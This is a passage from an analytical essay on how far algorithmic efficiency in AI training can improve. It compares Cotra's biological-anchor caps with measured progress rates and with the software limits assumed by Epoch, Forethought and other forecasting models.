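years until a cap runs out = cap in OOM ÷ log₁₀(yearly gain).

A threefold gain each year is 0.48 OOM a year. The table counts progress from the start of 2020 at three rates: this one, the low end of Ho's range, and Ho's best guess.

| Cap (OOM) | Anchors | 2-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lifetime, short-horizon network | 2026 | 2024 | 2022 |
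| 3 | Genome, medium-horizon network | 2030 | 2026 | 2023 |
| 4 | Long-horizon network | 2033 | 2028 | 2024 |
| 5 | Evolution | 2036 | 2030 | 2025 |

At threefold a year, progress totals 3.3 orders of magnitude (OOM) by the end of 2026, more than Cotra allowed for the whole century under four of the six anchors. At tenfold a year, progress has already used up every cap. But Ho's guess is about recent progress, and he thinks progress may have sped up as post-training grew, so the last column probably overstates progress in the early 2020s.

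All of these dates may be a few years too early, because Cotra's 2020 requirement already allows for what researchers could design in the two to five years after 2020. A threefold yearly improvement would use up a cap of 2 orders of magnitude in 2026 if counted from 2022, or in 2029 if counted from 2025.

### How researchers estimate a yearly rate

The threefold figure goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on Wikitext and Penn Treebank, two fixed collections of text. The results show each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. The researchers then fitted an equation in which loss falls as models get more parameters and data, and in which the same resources achieve more every year. In simplified form,

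effective computation = training FLOP × m^(years since the start).

The fit finds the yearly multiple m that best puts old and new models on the same curve. The computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more exact 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. At 8.4 months, algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year and reaches a cap of 2 OOM in 4.7 years, with a range of 2.5 to 7.9 years across the interval.

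The same 2026 paper reports a later result for ImageNet, the benchmark Cotra based her halving times on. Erdil and Besiroglu found in 2022 that the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved every 9 months, rather than the 16 months she had started from.

Applying the language-model rate to the caps has two problems. Most of the period it was measured over is before 2020, and that period includes the switch to the Transformer, which the caps don't cover. The multiple m also depends only on the date, as if every developer had equally good methods at any moment. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, pointed out that this can bias the result in either direction. Ho concedes that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower, in which case 2 OOM would last about 38 years.

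A simpler approach is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it over the years and see how fast their training computation falls. This often relies on very few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training computation. If that pace held for a year, the gain would be 5¹², or 244 million-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher, has a median of 16-fold a year across its trend lines. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, gives about sixfold a year.

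Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, took another route. They started from the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, and it doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. Their model splits this growth into two sources:

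growth in time horizon = slope × (growth in computation + growth in algorithmic efficiency).

The slope comes from comparing small and large models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family use the same algorithms and differ only in computation. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, with a similar slope in both families.

Suppose the slope is 0.5. The time horizon grows by 0.52 OOM a year, so the growth in computation and algorithms must add up to 1.03 OOM a year. OpenAI's computation grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon, which leaves 0.52 OOM, or 3.3-fold a year, for algorithms. The three researchers' estimate is about 3.5-fold. The agreement with the earlier figure is encouraging, but Ho's interval for this approach is 2-fold to 40-fold.

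### A fixed score and a transformative model

The caps limit savings on a transformative model, which nobody has trained, while all of these rates concern scores that some model has already reached. MIT CSAIL, where some of the 2024 study's researchers worked, quotes them as saying that their method doesn't measure progress on tasks like coding and maths. A saving on predicting Wikipedia text might carry over to a transformative model completely, partly or hardly at all.

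At threefold a year, algorithmic progress from 2020 to the end of 2026 comes to about 3.3 OOM. The lowest caps, for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, are 2 OOM. They would be used up by then if more than 60% of that progress carries over, unless the allowance in Cotra's starting figures covers the difference.

Some of the measured savings clearly don't apply to the first transformative model. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training computation. Estimates of this kind usually count distillation as a big gain in efficiency because they leave out the computation used to train the larger model. But distillation requires a larger model that has already been trained, so it can't reduce the computation needed to train the first transformative model.

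Measured progress can be much larger for matching an existing level of capability than for reaching a new one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that algorithmic improvements shared across the industry made training 7.5 times as efficient (0.9 OOM) over the period studied, while the computation needed for modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000-fold (3.9 OOM). The larger figure also includes improvements specific to one developer or model. The smaller figure is probably the better guide, because a transformative model would reach a new level of capability. That figure leaves more than half of even the lowest caps unused. The paper also finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold (1.8 OOM) in the computation they need for a given capability. This is nearly the whole cap for the lowest two anchors, so the total also depends on whose methods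 count as the state of the art.

Ho makes one comparison that starts from 2020 methods. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. He calculates a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year from how MMLU scores rise with computation in older GPT models. Over five years that comes to 1.5 to 3.5 OOM, a range that includes the caps of 2 and 3 OOM, though MMLU is far from a transformative task.

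By early 2026 the largest training runs had probably passed 1e26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). That is the lifetime anchor's median floor. If algorithmic progress had used up that cap and the median were right, one of these runs should have been enough to train a transformative model, yet the economy isn't doubling every two and a half years. This is rough evidence that the two assumptions aren't both true, but it doesn't show whether the lifetime median is too low or the algorithmic savings didn't carry over.

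### Better algorithms or better data

In February 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that most of the measured gain doesn't come from better learning algorithms. He counts the Transformer as one such improvement, and estimates that others have probably added less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. At that rate, progress from 2020 onward would reach the 2 OOM caps in about 2037 and the evolution cap in 2063.

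He attributes the rest to other causes. Developers have better training data, including expert answers they pay for and text that other models generate. They also tune their software to each new generation of chips, which can lower costs only so far because a chip can't do useful work more than 100% of the time. He argues that Epoch's measured rate includes continuing gains from the one-time switch to the Transformer, because that switch saves more in larger runs.

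Byrnes checked this story against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a 600-fold saving. His rough split is

600 = 6 (hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (tuning) × 8 (data).

Cheaper hardware and better tuning change the price of computation rather than the number of FLOP, so they don't count against a cap. The remaining saving is 40-fold, or 1.6 OOM, and only 0.7 OOM of it comes from learning algorithms. Byrnes chose these factors, rather than measuring them, to show that his account could fit the total.

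Several people disagreed with where Byrnes drew the line. One argued that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the technique behind reasoning models, is an algorithm even though it needs new data. A smaller model trained this way can match a larger one trained without it, which would normally count as a saving in computation. The data would also be useless without the algorithm, so the gains can't be cleanly divided between the two. Byrnes answered that he did consider these advances important, but objected to people quoting specific exponential rates for something he thought those rates didn't measure.

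Another commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues, on whom Byrnes relied, had tested about six of the field's more than 40 innovations. They had omitted Muon, for example, a newer training method that the commenter thought was worth about a factor of 2. One of the paper's authors replied that they had set out to explain the 2012 to 2023 estimate and had deliberately left out later advances. The same commenter pointed to Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that matched two 2023 model families on a test of common sense while using about a tenth of the computation. Byrnes thought that better data could explain this, since DeepMind had about 20 times as much book text. Because the older model was the more efficient one, the difference is also hard to interpret as progress over time.

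Ho had found his own estimate puzzling for a related reason. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, are almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the newer one about a million times as efficient. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that. He thinks most of the gain comes from better data, an argument he takes from Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. He thinks much of the rest comes from a few old inventions that help more in larger training runs. But he doubts these fully explain the gain, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

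In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Replacing both the 2019 recipe and data with those of 2025 reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year. The savings seem to overlap, because the two separate factors multiply to 44.

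| Estimate | Period | Learning algorithms | Algorithms and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, nanochat | 2019 to 2026 | 0.7 OOM | 1.6 OOM |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 2019 to 2025 | 0.6 OOM | 1.2 OOM |
| Gundlach and colleagues, without the switch to the Transformer | 2017 to 2023 | 1.0 OOM | No figure |

The last row is their 3,360-fold total divided by the 352-fold gain from the Transformer. All three estimates are below 2 OOM, even with data included, but they are probably too low. Patel and Han's largest runs used 1e19 FLOP, about a 30,000th of the compute used to train GPT-3, and some improvements help only in larger runs. None of the three estimates covers most of post-training, which Patel and Han think produced many of the gains of the last two years.

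### How much room each side leaves

Cotra's spreadsheet has no row for data. Better data reduces the FLOP needed, so a user can enter that reduction only as algorithmic progress, and it counts toward the cap like any other reduction. The source of past reductions doesn't change the forecast date, but it does affect how much further reduction is left to find.

If Ho's tenfold rate is right and most of it carries over, the caps are too low for every anchor, probably by a lot. Progress should also have slowed already if a cap were nearly used up, assuming the smooth curve used earlier, but Ho thinks progress may have sped up.

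On Byrnes's account most of each cap is unused, but ordinary improvements may not use much more of it. He leans towards thinking that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, unless they switch to a different kind of AI. This would make a cap of 1 or 2 OOM on ordinary improvements quite reasonable, even for the higher anchors. He also expects such a switch, and thinks the new approach would need very little computation. In Cotra's model that would be a breakthrough, which the caps leave out.

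Improvements in data could reach their own limit. Most of the text collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same crawl of the web, and filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only so much. If text written by models is a poor substitute, data will stop providing further savings, though it was the largest source of them in the experiment. Patel and Han have no particular reason to expect this, and they mention that AI researchers could speed up the work on data.

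The measurements since 2020 therefore make the 2 OOM caps doubtful but don't show how large the caps should be. Part of the past gain came from one-time changes, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats as weak evidence against inferring the amount of future progress from past progress.

### What would show that a cap had been exceeded

A cap limits the ratio between the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods and the compute needed with later ones, and nobody knows either amount. Training such a model would reveal only the second. Suppose a company did it in 2032 with 1e29 FLOP. If 2020 methods would have needed 1e30 FLOP, algorithms had improved by 1 OOM, which is within every cap, but if they would have needed 1e35, the improvement was 6 OOM, which exceeds every cap.

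To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to train a series of models with 2020 methods, measure how performance rose with computation and extend the trend to the transformative level. If the trend reached that level at 1e35 FLOP, the extrapolation would extend about nine orders of magnitude beyond today's largest runs. Ho already calls Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation of five orders of magnitude heroic. The comparison would also fail if 2020 methods could never reach the transformative level.

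Researchers could run a partial test sooner by comparing 2020 methods with current ones on long, varied tasks that only the best current models complete. They would have to count the computation behind any larger model that served as a teacher or wrote training data. A more than 100,000-fold saving in computation that didn't shrink as the tasks got harder would be strong evidence against all six caps. If the saving stayed below 100-fold for a decade while spending on research and computation kept growing, the 2 OOM caps would look about right. Spending would have to keep growing because Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to slow whenever growth in computation does, even if algorithms are far from a limit.

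## How other models set a limit on software progress

Measurements since 2020 can't show where algorithmic progress will end, so later forecasters have also had to assume a limit. Their limits differ in both size and definition. A limit may be the least computation that could train a given AI, or the most capable AI that a given amount of computation could train. Forecasters also count progress from different years, and only some give reasons for the number they chose.

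### One limit for every case

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecasting model with the same parts as Cotra's, but it estimates the training requirement from trends in language models instead of from the brain. Language models get better at predicting text in a regular way as their training computation grows. Epoch extends that trend to estimate the computation at which a human judge could no longer reliably tell a model's scientific writing from an expert's over roughly the length of a paper, and uses that as the requirement. Epoch calls this method the Direct Approach.

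Epoch's model limits how much more efficient algorithms can become than they were in 2023. The limit is a probability distribution with a median of 5.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) and an 80% range from 2.2 to 12. The default range came from an internal poll, and Epoch gives no argument for it. Each run of the simulation draws the limit and the training requirement independently, so a higher requirement does not come with more room for improvement, whereas Cotra's caps rise from 2 to 5 OOM as the anchor's requirement increases.

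Growth slows near the limit according to the formula

actual gain = limit × (1 − e^(−unlimited gain ÷ limit)),

where "unlimited gain" is how far algorithms would have improved with no limit. Both gains and the limit are multiples here, such as 1,000-fold, and not numbers of OOM. This makes the slowdown late and short. When the unlimited gain is a tenth of the limit, algorithms still improve at 95% of full speed. When it equals the limit, they improve at 58% of full speed and are only 0.2 OOM short of the limit. When it is three times the limit, the speed has dropped to 16%. In Epoch's technical specification the median speed is about 0.37 OOM a year, so the fall from 95% to 16% takes only about four years. Cotra's curve slows in OOM and spreads the same change over decades.

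The limit has little effect on Epoch's median date for transformative AI, which is 2029. At the median rate of progress, algorithms improve by about 2.6 orders of magnitude between 2022 and 2029, and about 86% of the limits in the distribution are higher than that. A low limit matters more in the runs where transformative AI is still unaffordable in the 2040s.

At first, Epoch took the speed of algorithmic progress from an internal poll as well. In July 2023 it switched to Erdil and Besiroglu's measurements of image classifiers, but the limit still comes from a poll.

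To also allow for someone finding a better approach than training a large model to imitate human reasoning, Epoch lowered the training requirement instead of raising the limit. It moved every requirement two-sevenths of the way towards 1e25 FLOP on a log scale, so 1e32 becomes 1e30. This gives new approaches some weight in the central estimate, which Cotra's caps don't do.

### Counting up from the human brain

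Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) reaches a much larger number, and gives its reasons. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and it describes the essay as a rough research note. The argument has five steps:

1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 1e24 FLOP.
2. GPT-6, which was still a future model, would take 1e29 FLOP if the jump from GPT-4 were as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
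3. If a FLOP does as much useful work in GPT-6 as in a brain, GPT-6 learns 5 OOM less efficiently than a person.
4. Better data and better learning algorithms than the brain's could add another 4 to 10 OOM.
5. The total is 9 to 15 OOM, with a midpoint of 12.

The figure in the second step now looks too high, since the largest training runs had probably only passed 1e26 FLOP by early 2026. If GPT-6 took 1e27 FLOP, the gap in the third step would be 3 OOM and the total would be 7 to 13 OOM. The third step is also a convenient assumption, and Forethought points out that a FLOP in GPT-6 might do more or less than one in a brain.

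The essay's limit on chips is better supported. Landauer's limit, a result in physics, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which allows at most 3e20 erasures per joule. If a FLOP involves about ten erasures, no ordinary chip can do more than 3e19 FLOP per joule. Current chips do about 1e13, so engineers have roughly 6.5 OOM left, or more if they can build computers that avoid erasing bits. Forethought has no comparable law for software, and bases its estimate of 12 OOM on a comparison with people and a list of ways to learn better than they do.

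### What could be better than human learning

The 4 to 10 OOM in the fourth step come from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025). They ask how far AI could improve if it did all the research on its own software while the supply of chips stayed fixed. They start with an AI that could replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume training it takes 1e28 FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch expected the largest lab to manage by 2030. That is 4 OOM more than the compute of a human lifetime, and they widen this gap to a range of 2 to 6 OOM.

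Next they list what could make learning more efficient than it is in people:

| Source of gain | Size | OOM |
|---|---|---|
| More data for a network as large as the brain | 10 to 100,000-fold | 1 to 5 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10-fold | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better material | 3 to 300-fold | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100-fold | 0.5 to 2 |
| Extending the differences between people | 3 to 10-fold | 0.5 to 1 |
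| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30-fold | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10-fold | 0.5 to 1 |

The first row is the largest and has the most explicit calculation. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) suggest that a language model should see about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of its parameters. A brain has about 1e14 synapses, so by that rule it would need 2e15 data points. At one a second, a person gets about 1e9 in 30 years, which is two million times too few. If the rule held for brains, a smaller network trained on far more data could match a brain's performance with 4 to 5 OOM less computation. Brains may follow a quite different rule, so the low end of the range is 10-fold.

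Some of the other rows also have an identifiable basis. People study for at most about eight hours a day, and much of what they learn has nothing to do with AI research. A synapse can adjust only to what happens near it, while gradient descent updates a whole network at once. The row for differences between people uses a rough calculation that equates doubling a lifetime's computation with about 30 IQ points, so another 100 points would correspond to about 10 times as much computation. The range for fundamentally better algorithms is closer to a guess. It rests on the argument that evolution searched blindly and had to fit the brain's learning algorithm into a genome of about 1e9 bits, a limit that software doesn't have.

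The rows add up to between 4 and 14 OOM. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper end to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 OOM needed to match a person gives 6 to 16 OOM in total.

They also express these distances in "years of AI progress". Effective training computation has recently grown about tenfold a year, so one OOM counts as one year, and the range beyond the brain is 4 to 10 years. The paper attributes half of that growth to better software and the other half to more physical computation, so software alone would take about 8 to 20 calendar years to cover the range at its recent pace. They expect AI systems doing the research to be much faster, and give about a 20% chance that more than ten years of AI progress happen within one calendar year.

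### The dispute over the range

One reader objected that almost nothing supports these ranges, and asked why better material should be worth at most 300-fold rather than 3,000-fold or three million-fold. The known physical limits barely constrain the answer. The reader also worried that a 40-page paper with a simulation would make the guesses look firmer than they were.

One of the authors replied that they had interviewed people about possible gains, asked them to guess the sizes, and had others review the results. The author agreed that the real uncertainty was probably larger than the paper's, but didn't accept that the range was uninformative. Readers can see roughly where several of the numbers come from, and the interviews might have turned up no large improvements on the brain. The authors then added a warning that the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork and that some gains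 could plausibly exceed their upper figures.

This is a better response to the charge of false precision than to the question about 300-fold. Nothing in the list makes 3,000-fold unlikely, so the upper ends of the ranges mostly reflect what the interviewees found believable.

A correction to the authors' arithmetic suggests the same. They had originally added the upper ends to 12 OOM, until another reader pointed out that the sum was 14. They corrected the sum but left the top of the final range at 10. The low end follows from the list, but the high end is a judgement. That judgement affects the results. When one of the authors raised the high end from 10 to 16 OOM, the chance of more than ten years of progress within one year rose from around 15% to around 25%.

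Adding up all the low ends and all the high ends also gives an odd range, since a total of 4 OOM requires all seven gains to be as small as the authors thought possible. If the gains are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the total has an 80% chance of being between about 7 and 11 OOM, with a median of 9. The midpoint of the published range is 7. Overlap between the gains could justify the lower figure, but nobody has estimated how large the overlap is.

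Past efficiency gains are only a weak check on these limits. The paper notes that Epoch found no reliable case of training efficiency improving by much more than 2 orders of magnitude (OOM) at a fixed level of performance. The reader who found the slip replied that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOM between 1969 and 2005, but admitted that the example was somewhat cherry-picked. Transistors also started out much worse than anything in nature, whereas the 4 to 10 OOM are measured from the brain.

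### Ceilings in models where AI does the research

In Cotra's model, the limit only keeps a steady trend from continuing to absurd values. In models where AI improves its own software, a limit also prevents runaway growth. If each doubling of total research effort produces more than one doubling of software, an AI that does its own research speeds up with every improvement. Without a limit, software in the equations then becomes infinite in a finite time.

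Davidson and Houlden start with a median of 1.2 doublings of software per doubling of effort and let that number fall in a straight line to zero at the limit. It drops below one a sixth of the way there, so progress begins to slow after about 1.8 OOM if the limit is 11 OOM away, and after about 2.7 OOM if it is 16 OOM away. Their limit affects the speed of progress from the beginning, while Epoch's is barely noticeable until algorithms are within an OOM of it. Davidson and Houlden chose the straight line for simplicity and say it could be badly wrong in either direction.

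Davidson's earlier takeoff model, published through Open Philanthropy in 2023, also has a ceiling on software, and returns to research get worse as software approaches it. A footnote in the report's summary mentions the ceiling but gives no value or justification for it. The model starts from 2020 algorithms and uses Cotra's distribution of training requirements, but it treats software as a single multiplier on physical computation, so the ceiling is presumably the same whichever requirement turns out to be right.

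Davidson explains his choice of speeds. Like Cotra, he chose a slower pace than the measured ones, assuming that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years. He also estimated that each doubling of total spending on software research had produced about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. A ratio above one could let AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips, and he gave about a 65% chance to a temporary period of this kind. How far software could improve during that period depends partly on the ceiling.

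The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a looser limit. It extends the trend in METR's time horizons instead of using the brain to set the training requirement. Its last stage begins once AI has fully automated research on AI software, and ends with capabilities levelling off at "the limits of intelligence". This limit can't be converted into a number of orders of magnitude of training compute saved.

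The main brake in that model is that ideas get harder to find. Its equation for software efficiency is

growth in software = software^(1 − β) × research effort,

where a higher β means that each further percentage gain takes more effort. The equation has no maximum, since enough research effort would raise software from any level. Progress speeds up by itself only if AI systems get better at choosing and interpreting experiments faster than the experiments worth doing run out. In some simulations this doesn't happen, and the intelligence explosion fizzles out until developers get more computation. Progress can therefore stall well before any ceiling.

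### How far the numbers can share a scale

All of these limits can be written in OOM, but subtracting one from another is only sometimes meaningful.

| Model | What it limits | Counted from | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Savings in training a transformative model by 2100 | 2020 methods | 2 to 5 OOM, one value per anchor |
| Epoch AI | Efficiency of algorithms, with no end date | 2023 methods | Median 5.2 OOM, 80% range 2.2 to 12 |
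| Forethought, essay | Gain in effective computation from software | GPT-6 | About 12 OOM, range 9 to 15 |
| Forethought, paper | Gain in capability from a fixed amount of computation | The first AI that can automate AI research | 6 to 16 OOM |

Epoch's limit is the easiest to compare with Cotra's caps. Its 2023 baseline is close to hers, because her 2020 requirement already allows for a few more years of design work. About 7% of Epoch's distribution lies below 2 OOM, the cap for her lowest two anchors, 20% lies below 3 OOM, and 47% lies below 5 OOM. Compared with Epoch's poll, her lowest caps therefore look tight, while her highest is near the middle of the distribution.

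Forethought's totals can't go in the same column because they measure something else. Cotra asks how little computation could train an AI of a given ability, while Forethought asks how much better an AI could become with the same computation. Forethought warns in a footnote that the limit on reducing computation for a given ability could be much smaller. A comparison with the brain, which does about 1e15 FLOP a second, shows why. Training an equally capable AI with 4 OOM less computation than a brain does in a lifetime would mean using only as much as a brain does in about 28 hours. With 10 OOM less, it would mean using only as much as a brain does in a tenth of a second.

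Only the first 4 OOM of the estimate, from 1e28 FLOP down to a person's 1e24, can be compared directly with Cotra's cap, because capability stays the same over that range. The median of her lifetime anchor is also 1e28, but her cap limits algorithmic progress to 2 of those 4 OOM.

Even there, the starting dates differ. Suppose developers build Forethought's AI researcher in 2030, and algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020. That would be a gain of 4.8 OOM, so the same AI would have taken about 6e32 FLOP with 2020 methods. This figure lies between the medians of the short-horizon and genome anchors, whose caps are 2 and 3 OOM. Matching a person's efficiency would mean a total saving of 8.8 OOM.

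But this estimates how much progress is possible, whereas Cotra's caps are forecasts for 2100. The essay sets aside human constraints and notes that regulation or diminishing returns could slow progress long before it reaches any physical limit.

### A list, a poll and a judgement for each anchor

Forethought's list is the easiest of the three to correct. A neuroscientist who thinks that brains don't need 20 data points per synapse can change the first row and see how the total changes. But the total is biased downwards because the list can only include improvements somebody has thought of, and upwards because it multiplies gains that overlap. Forethought trimmed the upper end of its estimate to account for the overlap, but could do little about the missing improvements.

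Under Forethought's method, as under Cotra's, a larger training requirement leaves more room for progress. If Forethought's AI researcher took 1e30 FLOP to train instead of 1e28, it would be 6 OOM less efficient than a person instead of 4. Each extra OOM in the requirement adds a full OOM of room, whereas Cotra's caps rise by a little under a quarter of an OOM per extra OOM between the lowest and highest anchors. A forecaster who followed Forethought's method would keep the order of Cotra's caps but spread them much further apart. This would avoid the objection that the anchors end at different minimum compute requirements.

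A poll can't be corrected in this way because it has no steps to dispute. Its answers may also be less independent than they look if the respondents had all read the same few reports. But unlike Cotra's single values, a poll can show how unsure the respondents are.

Replacing the evolution anchor's cap with Epoch's distribution shows how much the limit affects the anchor's dates. With Cotra's other inputs and constant-speed progress, the anchor's median becomes affordable in 2067 if the limit is at least 6.4 OOM, which has about a 38% chance under Epoch's distribution. If the limit is below roughly 4.7 OOM, which has a 43% chance, the median stays unaffordable all century. The remaining 19% covers limits between these values, including Cotra's cap of 5 OOM, which gives 2078.
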